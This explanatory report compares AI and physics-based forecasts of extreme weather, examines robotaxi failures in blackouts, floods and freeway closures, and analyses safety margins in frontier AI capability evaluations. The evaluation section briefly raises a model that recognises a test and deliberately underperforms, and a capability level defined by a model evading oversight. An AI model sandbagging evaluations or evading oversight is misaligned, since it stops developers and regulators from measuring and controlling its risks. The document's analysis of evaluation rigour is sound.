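AI ensembles have not solved the problem of forecasting tropical cyclone intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength. In 2025, however, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared, and Google's GenCast did so for 78%. Both AI ensembles also located the strongest winds more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did.

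The AI ensembles' peak winds were too weak at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI ensembles' members were also too similar to one another, so the actual wind was too often outside their range. An emergency planner could therefore get a better idea of where a storm will hit but underestimate the damage. Chalumeau and colleagues selected only storms that became hurricanes, so their results don't show how often the models predict hurricanes that never form.

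The weak winds may come from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. Results from Google's WeatherNext Cyclones support this explanation. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained the model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its intensity forecasts were more accurate on average than those of HAFS, a specialised US physics-based model with a much finer grid. Better training data can therefore correct much of the weakness, at least for storms like those in the records. The average doesn't show how well the model would forecast a storm stronger than any in those records.

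A good average can also hide errors in forecasts of a storm's path. Pangu-Weather predicts cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that it does worse than they do on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### How the verdict differs by hazard

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models. Their search excluded preprints, so it missed both October 2026 studies of AI ensembles and record temperatures. With those studies included, the case against AI forecasts of record heat and cold is weak. Single AI forecasts understate such records, but largely because they are averages of possible outcomes, and whether they outperform HRES depends on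 the reference used to score them. The main uncertainty is whether the ensembles' success in 2022 will hold in other years and for heat far beyond the old record.

For wind, at least part of the failure comes from the models. Single AI forecasts had larger errors on observed wind records against both references, and most of the ensembles in the 2022 test had trouble with the most extreme winds. In a similar example from the review, Bris, a regional AI model, missed the strongest winds near the centre of Storm Poly.

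How well AI models forecast record rainfall is the most open question. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable, and neither study of ensembles and records covered it. Another open question is whether current models can forecast an event stronger than any previous similar event anywhere in the world. The FourCastNet experiment suggests that they can't, but nobody seems to have repeated it with the latest ensembles. The answer matters for researchers who use AI emulators to sample storms too rare to observe.

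AI and physics-based models can also predict different parts of the same event well. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the time and place of the front's arrival more accurately than operational physics-based models, but they did not reproduce the sharp temperature drop. A high-resolution physics-based model came closer. Messori and colleagues report that combining the two kinds of model often improves forecasts of extremes.

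Until forecasters routinely combine AI and physics-based models, the better choice depends partly on how much it costs to act on a warning. The review describes a comparison of AIFS, an AI model, and HRES, a physics-based one, on extreme temperatures and winds. HRES caught more of the extremes, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap relative to the possible loss, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms, so it was more valuable where protection is expensive.

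## Driverless cars in blackouts, floods and road closures

Driverless cars, like AI weather models, perform well on average but have trouble in some unusual conditions. Unlike forecasts, the cars can also get in one another's way, because many of them can encounter the same condition on shared streets at once. In this section, a fleet passes if it has fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

### The average record

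Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on a regularly updated web page. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 crashes instead of 1,020. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. The human rates come from police records, which Waymo weights toward the districts where its cars drive most. For the 82% figure, it also adds an allowance for unreported crashes.

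The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar result with older data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The comparison includes only 64 driverless crashes, so the results for individual cities are less certain. They range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin. The study also relies on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to report.

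The two analyses agree closely on injuries, which is good evidence that the cars are safer than people in ordinary city driving. They provide much less evidence about rare conditions. If 0.1% of Waymo's miles were in some unusual condition, and its cars had injury crashes there at ten times the average human rate, that would add about ten crashes to the 180, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the difficult situations that people face, because their crash rate is so low. This is a good argument about situations that come up often, such as another driver running a red light, but not about those that make up a tiny share of the miles.

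Waymo's comparison leaves out some outcomes. Waymo considers its mileage too low to assess deaths separately, and the total is still just short of RAND's minimum of 275 million miles. The comparison also excludes freeways, where the cars have driven much less. It counts a car that stops in a bad place only if a crash follows, so it omits cases where a robotaxi holds up an ambulance but no crash results.

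### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in unclear cases a car may request confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and it waits for the answer. In its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It also said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

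Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the blackout area at some point. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the signals. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Over the whole period its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion.

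The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. The agency concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, but thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

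Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests that began at 5 pm, can't account for one earlier incident. At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company said the surge had delayed both hotline answers and remote help for the cars. The same surge that stranded cars therefore also delayed the dispatchers who needed them moved. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

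Critics disagreed with Waymo about what had failed. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was operational management rather than software, and that Waymo should have stopped the service sooner. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, he urged regulators to make companies prove they could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said in the same report that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both support requiring further permits once a company's fleet passes a certain size.

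In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to how the industry defines a safe stop. The engineering standard for driving automation uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for years that the standard needs a minimum requirement for what qualifies, and he cites the cars that stopped in intersections and traffic lanes to show why.

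Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let it act sooner. It can also now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests for help. Waymo seems to accept part of Koopman's diagnosis, because the alert addresses how quickly managers respond. California now requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and lets local officials close areas to the cars during emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

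### When every car asks for help at once

Stopping to ask a remote operator for help is a sensible fallback for one car, because other drivers can go round it and it soon moves on. The same fallback can fail for a fleet if the cars ask more often than the operators can answer. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and each request takes an operator one minute. If each car asks once every ten hours, the requests take 100 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy about two operators. If each car asks six times an hour, they take 6,000 minutes and occupy 100 operators.

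Suppose the company has 20 operators on duty, ten times as many as it normally needs. They can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the queue grows until about 800 cars are standing still. The 200 cars still moving then make 20 new requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can answer. Each stopped car waits about 39 minutes for an operator, who then takes one minute to help it.

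This failure is abrupt. The 20 operators can keep up until each car needs help about 1.2 times per hour of driving, but at 2.4 times, half the fleet is standing still. A test of one car would never find this limit, because a single car gets an answer at once. The example also supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have acted sooner, since the same 20 operators could serve 200 cars with hardly any delay, even if each car needed help six times an hour. But clearing the streets takes time, and cars returning to the depot still have to cross dark signals, which may help explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended the service.

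The harm can also grow faster than the number of stopped cars, because one car may leave a lane open while several can close the street. A quarter of the 42 incidents in San Francisco involved more than one driverless car. An estimate of expected harm based on cars that stopped one at a time would therefore be too low for a blackout. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of stopped robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire, when blocked streets would do the most damage.

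Longer waits also lower the confidence a car needs before crossing without asking. Suppose a wrong crossing counts as 1,000 units of harm and a one-minute wait counts as 1. By the earlier rule for abstaining, the car should ask unless it is 99.9% sure. If the wait lasts 40 minutes and counts as 40, being 96% sure is enough. Waymo's blackout marking could reduce requests without adding risk if knowing why a signal is dark makes a car's judgement more accurate. If the marking only makes cars cross at lower confidence, Waymo has accepted more risk at each crossing in exchange for fewer blocked streets.

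A fleet can also stop together without any surge in requests. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, caused at least 100 robotaxis to stop in the middle of the road. So many stops from one malfunction suggest the cars shared a fault. It could have been in their software, their network connection or a central server, and each would need a different remedy.

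### Floods, smoke and closed lanes

The cars' caution caused much of the trouble in the blackout, but in several cases in 2026, cars kept going when they should have stopped. Companies' recall reports to NHTSA describe some of these cases in detail.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes an incident in San Antonio that month, probably the same one, in which water swept a Waymo car into a creek.

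Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it kept them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This reduced the cars' exposure to floods only when Waymo knew about the risk in time, and it didn't change how a car would respond to a flood. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta, and another empty Waymo car got stuck. Waymo said the flooding had begun before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The company didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

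On 20 June, an empty car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not marked with cones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out with remote guidance. Zoox found no other event of this kind and no injuries, but it recalled all 105 vehicles that had the software and updated them by 15 July.

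A week before that update, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Such scenes are rare for any one car, but Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it would meet a once-in-a-million-miles scene several times a week.

Closed freeway lanes have been the most persistent problem. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company stopped driving on freeways, updated the software and began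 returning to them on 25 June.

The same kind of failure happened again in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes a November recall filing in which Waymo reported 11 more entries into closed freeway lanes. Eight happened between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then narrowed the conditions in which the cars could use freeways, but three more cars entered a coned-off work zone on 9 November.

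On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited two incidents. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates them to 5 November, when three cars entered a construction zone, and 6 November, when a car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in its other cities, and pointed out that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything.

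The absence of collisions in 11 entries is weak evidence that the entries were harmless. By the zero-failure bound, it rules out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry. The bound also assumes that the entries were independent, which is doubtful because several cars drove into the same closure. The crash comparison can't show whether the entries were harmless either, because it leaves out freeways and ends in June. The department acted on repeated near misses without waiting for a crash, much as a tester uses a risk score to learn from trials without failures.

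Waymo had announced a remedy before each of these problems returned, and the same happened with school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a 2025 software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after the update. Repeat incidents show that a remedy for past cases didn't cover enough of the later ones, but they don't prove that it did nothing. Waymo's fleet grew by about 18% between its May and November recalls, and nobody can say whether the failure rate rose or fell without knowing how many floods or closures the cars encountered.

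### A fallback that made the harm worse

Driverless cars also need a fallback for after a collision, and the best one is usually to pull over out of traffic. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision and began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously hurt (Shepardson and Sophia, 2025, *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue*). Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company later closed.

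The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while many of the cars in the blackout should have moved out of the way. A rule to always stay put or always move would have made one of the two cases worse. The right fallback depends on facts a car may not have, such as what is under it or how many other cars are waiting for help. In Atlanta, a passenger told the AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over to safety in a church parking lot that was flooded.

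### Three causes

The cases fall into three groups, although some belong to more than one. In the first, the car didn't recognise the condition. In the second, it requested help but its support was overloaded. In the third, its fallback was unsuitable.

| Case | Main cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Overloaded support, then unsuitable fallback | Cars waited in traffic for answers |
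| Flooded road, April 2026 | Unsuitable fallback | Car detected the water, slowed and drove on |
| Fire scene, June 2026 (Zoox) | Unrecognised condition | Car entered the scene, then braked hard |
| Closed lanes in Phoenix, April 2026 | Unrecognised condition | Cars drove past closure signs |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Unrecognised condition, wrong priorities, or both | Cars drove between cones |
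| Cruise collision, 2023 | Unrecognised condition, then unsuitable fallback | Car pulled over with a person underneath |
| Wuhan stoppage | Unknown | At least 100 cars stopped |

A collision in May 2026 shows that recognising a condition once may not be enough. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the road ahead cleared, the car drove off without a signal and hit another vehicle. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it stopped for the officer.

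Testers can look for unrecognised conditions and unsuitable fallbacks with one car on a closed track, provided they think of the right scene. They could flood a lane, fill it with smoke or hide the officer for ten seconds. But overloaded support depends on the number of cars, the number of operators and how quickly managers react, so testers have to test the whole company under strain, for example by simulating a blackout and sending its operators many requests at once.

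San Francisco has asked the state to require something similar. It wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and update them as the fleets grow. Companies would also test the plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where an agency asks, on the road. Streetsblog argues that the federal performance standards now being prepared should also test how a car behaves when the ordinary rules of the road no longer apply.

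## How safety margins are measured and reported

Nobody can test a fleet of cars in every kind of blackout before it goes into service, or test a language model on every prompt before its release. Engineers leave a safety margin for conditions they haven't tested, such as by making a bridge strong enough for much heavier traffic than they expect. AI developers say they leave similar margins in tests for dangerous capabilities, though their published policies seldom specify the size. In this section's engineering examples, a system passes by exceeding a required minimum, while in the AI examples, a model passes by staying below a capability threshold.

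### Safety factors

The simplest measure is the safety factor, a structure's strength divided by the largest load it should ever carry. A beam that can hold 150 tonnes and carries at most 100 has a safety factor of 1.5. Buildings commonly have a factor of about 2. Aircraft designers often use 1.5 because extra strength adds weight, and they compensate with strict quality control and maintenance.

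A safety factor doesn't show how likely a failure is, because that also depends on how much the strength varies. In the table, three factories make beams whose strengths follow a bell curve, and every beam has to carry 100 tonnes.

| Factory | Average strength | Standard deviation | Safety factor | Beams that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 1.5 | 3 in 10 million |
| B | 150 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 1.5 | 1 in 21 |
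| C | 120 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 1.2 | 3 in 100,000 |

Beams from factories A and B have the same safety factor, but B's fail more than 100,000 times as often as A's. C's beams have the smallest safety factor, so a buyer who knew only the safety factors would rank C last, even though B's beams fail about 1,500 times as often as C's.

### Comparing the margin with the uncertainty

After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, its weapons laboratories had to judge from computer models, old test data and smaller experiments whether ageing warheads would still work. They developed a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which compares the margin, M, with the uncertainty, U. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the method for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US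 government.

Eardley and colleagues explain margin and uncertainty with a petrol engine. If the spark's energy is above a threshold, the fuel burns and releases nearly the same amount of heat however strong the spark is. If the energy is slightly below the threshold, the fuel doesn't ignite. They call the region around the threshold a cliff, and an engine that runs near it can fail abruptly. The margin is how far the spark's normal energy exceeds the threshold, and the uncertainty is how far below normal that energy might fall.

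The threshold can be uncertain too. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a later review, therefore calculates U by adding how far the system might fall short of its estimated performance to how far the true threshold might lie above its estimate. According to the review, M/U should be well above 1.

How far the margin must exceed U depends on what U means. If U is an absolute limit, a margin slightly larger than U is enough. If U is one standard deviation of a bell curve, a margin of 3U gives a failure rate of 0.13%. Eardley and colleagues warn that errors with long tails require a much larger ratio of margin to U. Their example is the Lorentzian curve, which resembles a bell curve but has far heavier tails. A margin of three times its half-width leaves a failure rate of about 10%, and reducing that to 0.13% would require about 236 half-widths.

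At the time of the National Academies' review, the laboratories hadn't agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. With a normal distribution and an M/U ratio of 1.5, the failure rate is 6.7% if U is one standard deviation and 0.13% if it is two. M also has more than one definition. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before dividing by U, so their ratio is 1 lower for the same system.

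A single ratio also combines random variation with lack of knowledge. Suppose 10% of devices of one type are defective, and the defects are independent. Someone who uses two devices has a 99% chance that at least one works. If there is instead a 10% chance that the whole design is flawed, a second device doesn't help, and the chance of success stays at 90%. The National Academies recommend distinguishing these cases as far as possible, because M/U can be the same in both.

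The ratio is most useful for following one system over time. For example, as the gas in a warhead's gas bottle ages, a falling ratio can show when to replace the bottle. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, managers at one laboratory said QMU was helping them replace pass/fail criteria for components with probabilities that depend on age.

### A model 12 points below the threshold

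The same comparison applies to dangerous-capability tests. In an invented example, a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The current model completes 38%, so it passes with a margin of 12 percentage points. Before relying on that margin, the developer lists what could put the model's true ability above 38%, either now or before the next test.

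| Source of uncertainty | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better prompting than the evaluators used | 6 points |
| Sampling error | 5 points |
| Progress before the next test | 8 points |
| Total | 19 points |

M/U is 12/19, or about 0.63. If everything on the list turned out badly, the model would be able to complete 57% of the tasks before its next test. The model passed, but the developer can't rule out that the model will cross the threshold unnoticed.

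The developer can reduce some of these uncertainties. Limiting the sampling error to 5 points at 95% confidence requires about 360 independent tasks. With 40 tasks, the error would be 15 points, which is more than the whole margin. Testing twice as often would roughly halve the allowance for progress.

Searching harder for better prompts reduces the shortfall only if the evaluators find little. If they find a prompt that adds 4 points, the score rises to 42% and the remaining allowance for prompting falls to 2 points. The margin is then 8 points and the uncertainty is 15, so the shortfall is still 7 points. But if a thorough search finds nothing and the developer can justify cutting the allowance to 1 point, the shortfall drops from 7 points to 2.

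### Whether adding the uncertainties is too cautious

Adding all three terms assumes that everything goes wrong at once. Engineers often use a milder rule, the root-mean-square combination, which squares the errors, adds the squares and takes the square root. Eardley and colleagues describe this as customary when errors are independent, and adding as the more conservative choice. For the invented model, the milder rule gives √(6² + 5² + 8²), or 11.2 points, while adding gives 19. The 12-point margin is therefore just sufficient under the milder rule but insufficient under the stricter one.

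The milder rule fits poorly here because it treats errors as equally likely to raise or lower the result. Sampling error can do either, but better prompting and further progress almost always raise a model's score. If 6 and 8 points are the developer's best guesses, the expected score before the next test is 52%, which is over the threshold even without an allowance for sampling error.

If 6 and 8 points are upper limits instead, adding them does overstate the likely result. Suppose the gain from prompting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6 points, the gain from progress anything from 0 to 8, and all the errors are independent. The model then has about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold before the next test, which is high if crossing it could lead to a disaster. If an unnoticed crossing is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the developer should hold a review whenever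 the chance exceeds 1%.

Another objection is that the list may count the same gain twice. If the developer estimated progress from the scores of past models, and testers' prompts improved over the same period, the 8 points for progress may already include the 6 for better prompts. Removing the overlap entirely would reduce the total to 13 points, still more than the margin.

One reason to add uncertainties, according to the National Academies, is that analysts often have no basis for assigning probabilities to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and can only set limits on it. Nobody knows how likely it is that a much more effective attack prompt exists, so a developer can't average over the possibilities. If such a prompt does exist, it will work for every attacker who learns of it, just as a design flaw affects every unit built to that design.

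The 19-point total may be too small. Naptime's better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate by 66 points, eleven times the 6 points allowed for scaffolding here. The list also leaves out any error in the 50% threshold itself. If a model could cause serious harm once it completed 40% of the tasks, the margin would be only 2 points. A model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly would add another error, which the developer may be unable to bound.

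### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A developer can use this calculation to set an alert threshold, a lower score that gives warning before a model reaches the capability threshold. Subtracting all 19 points from 50% puts the alert at 31%, so a model that scores 38% would trigger it. With the root-mean-square rule, the alert would be at about 39%, and the same model would not trigger it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches one of these levels if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale. The framework also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. These alert thresholds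 can draw on test results, experts' assessments and other information.

The framework calls the distance between the two a safety buffer but gives no figure for it. Under the framework, the company might respond to faster progress by testing more often or adjusting the alert thresholds. If the hypothetical model improves by 2 points a month and the next test is in four months, progress takes up 8 points of the buffer. If the pace doubles, the developer can test every two months or lower the alert from 31% to 23%.

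This calculation requires a known interval between tests, which the framework doesn't provide. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if it believes improvements could seriously weaken its case for the model's safety. It may run lighter versions of its early-warning tests to decide this. A buffer designed to last until the next full assessment therefore has to cover a period of unknown length.

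The company also says that other people may work much harder than its own evaluators to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, for example with better prompting, so its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to put in much more effort than it does. There it may also use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consults experts as needed and prepares a response plan. The plan will usually involve safeguards, but it may include changing the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level. The framework doesn't define "distant".

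Changing an alert threshold after a model reaches it can be reasonable if the developer has reduced the uncertainty that the threshold allows for. Suppose the developer in the example responds to the alert by running six times as many tasks, which cuts the sampling error from 5 points to 2, and by searching for better prompts until it can justify an allowance of only 1 point. The total uncertainty is now 11 points, so the alert can move from 31% to 39%, and the model at 38% falls just below it. Moving the alert to 39% without reducing any of the uncertainties would only stop it from triggering.

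Outsiders can't tell these cases apart unless the company publishes both values and its reasons. The framework's provision for informing governments applies to models that have reached a critical level and pose an unmitigated and serious risk to public safety, not to models that have only triggered an alert.

Version 3.1 also introduces tracked capability levels, which are set lower and cover significant but less severe risks. One of them applies to a model that is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that the company "cannot rule out" it significantly undermining human control. Because this threshold depends on what the company can rule out, a developer that knows less about its model will reach the level sooner, provided it acknowledges its uncertainty.

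### The safety margin in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to use a safety margin. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company then decides whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk.

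The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty. First, the source of the risk may change, for example if a model improves after the assessment. The 8 points in the invented example match this kind. Second, the assessment itself may be wrong, including by failing to draw out a model's abilities. The 6 points for prompting and the 5 for sampling would cover this. Third, the safeguards may be weak, and attackers might get round them or switch them off. The example has no term for this because it measures the model's ability before any safeguards.

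The Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example of uncertainty in an assessment. This would help companies choose safety margins, because a developer could check how far models exceeded its past forecasts. If some models had improved by 12 points between tests, a margin of 8 points would be hard to defend.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and it lets companies express the estimated risk in words such as "moderate". *Safety & Security Framework* drafts that follow the Code can therefore be vague in the same ways.

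 The outline of a sample framework by METR (2025), for example, also calls for "appropriate safety margins".

The Code is stricter about reporting. Before putting a model on the market, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report detailing its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. The report goes to a regulator, so a company can meet this requirement without telling the public how large its margin is. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which expresses the distance to the next tier in time instead of test points. It can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

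### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic used to describe its safety margin in words. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version (2026) says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, and commits Anthropic to publishing reports that assess overall risk.

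OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds: High, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, at which it could open up unprecedented ones. In May 2026 the company added a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

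The clearest numbers in the developers' policies are about AI research. The OpenAI threshold in the table comes from a quotation in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Developer | A threshold for AI research | Possible unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Cost relative to the team |
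| Anthropic | AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | Rate relative to the baseline |
| OpenAI | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Time per generation |

Even these thresholds need a statement of uncertainty. Anthropic explains that if AI normally improves 9-fold a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. But if the normal rate could be anywhere from 6-fold to 12-fold, the doubled rate could be anywhere from 36-fold to 144-fold, and nobody could tell whether a year of 81-fold progress had crossed the threshold.

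Public statements about particular models can be just as hard to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and experts' assessments, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and said this had made work on monitoring and containment more urgent.

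"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because uncertainty counts against the model. In the invented example, it means the margin is smaller than the uncertainty. But the phrase fits both a model that scores 38% with 19 points of uncertainty and one that scores 49% with 2 points. The first model's developer most needs better tests, while the second's most needs safeguards. Readers could distinguish these cases if they were given a score, a threshold and a range of error.

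When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to rely on threshold assessments alone. Such reports can give more explanation than a pass/fail verdict, but they can also make models harder to compare unless each report includes the same few figures.

### How the frameworks scored

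Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

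| Area | Median company | Best company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company could score by adopting the best practice that any of the 12 had already published. This score is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting thresholds and deciding how much risk to accept. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their risk thresholds. None scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance,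 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't make clear what probability of such harm it would accept.

Companies also differed in how often they promised to test, which determines how much progress between tests a safety margin has to cover. Anthropic scored 100% for setting intervals in both time and computing power. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising a test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

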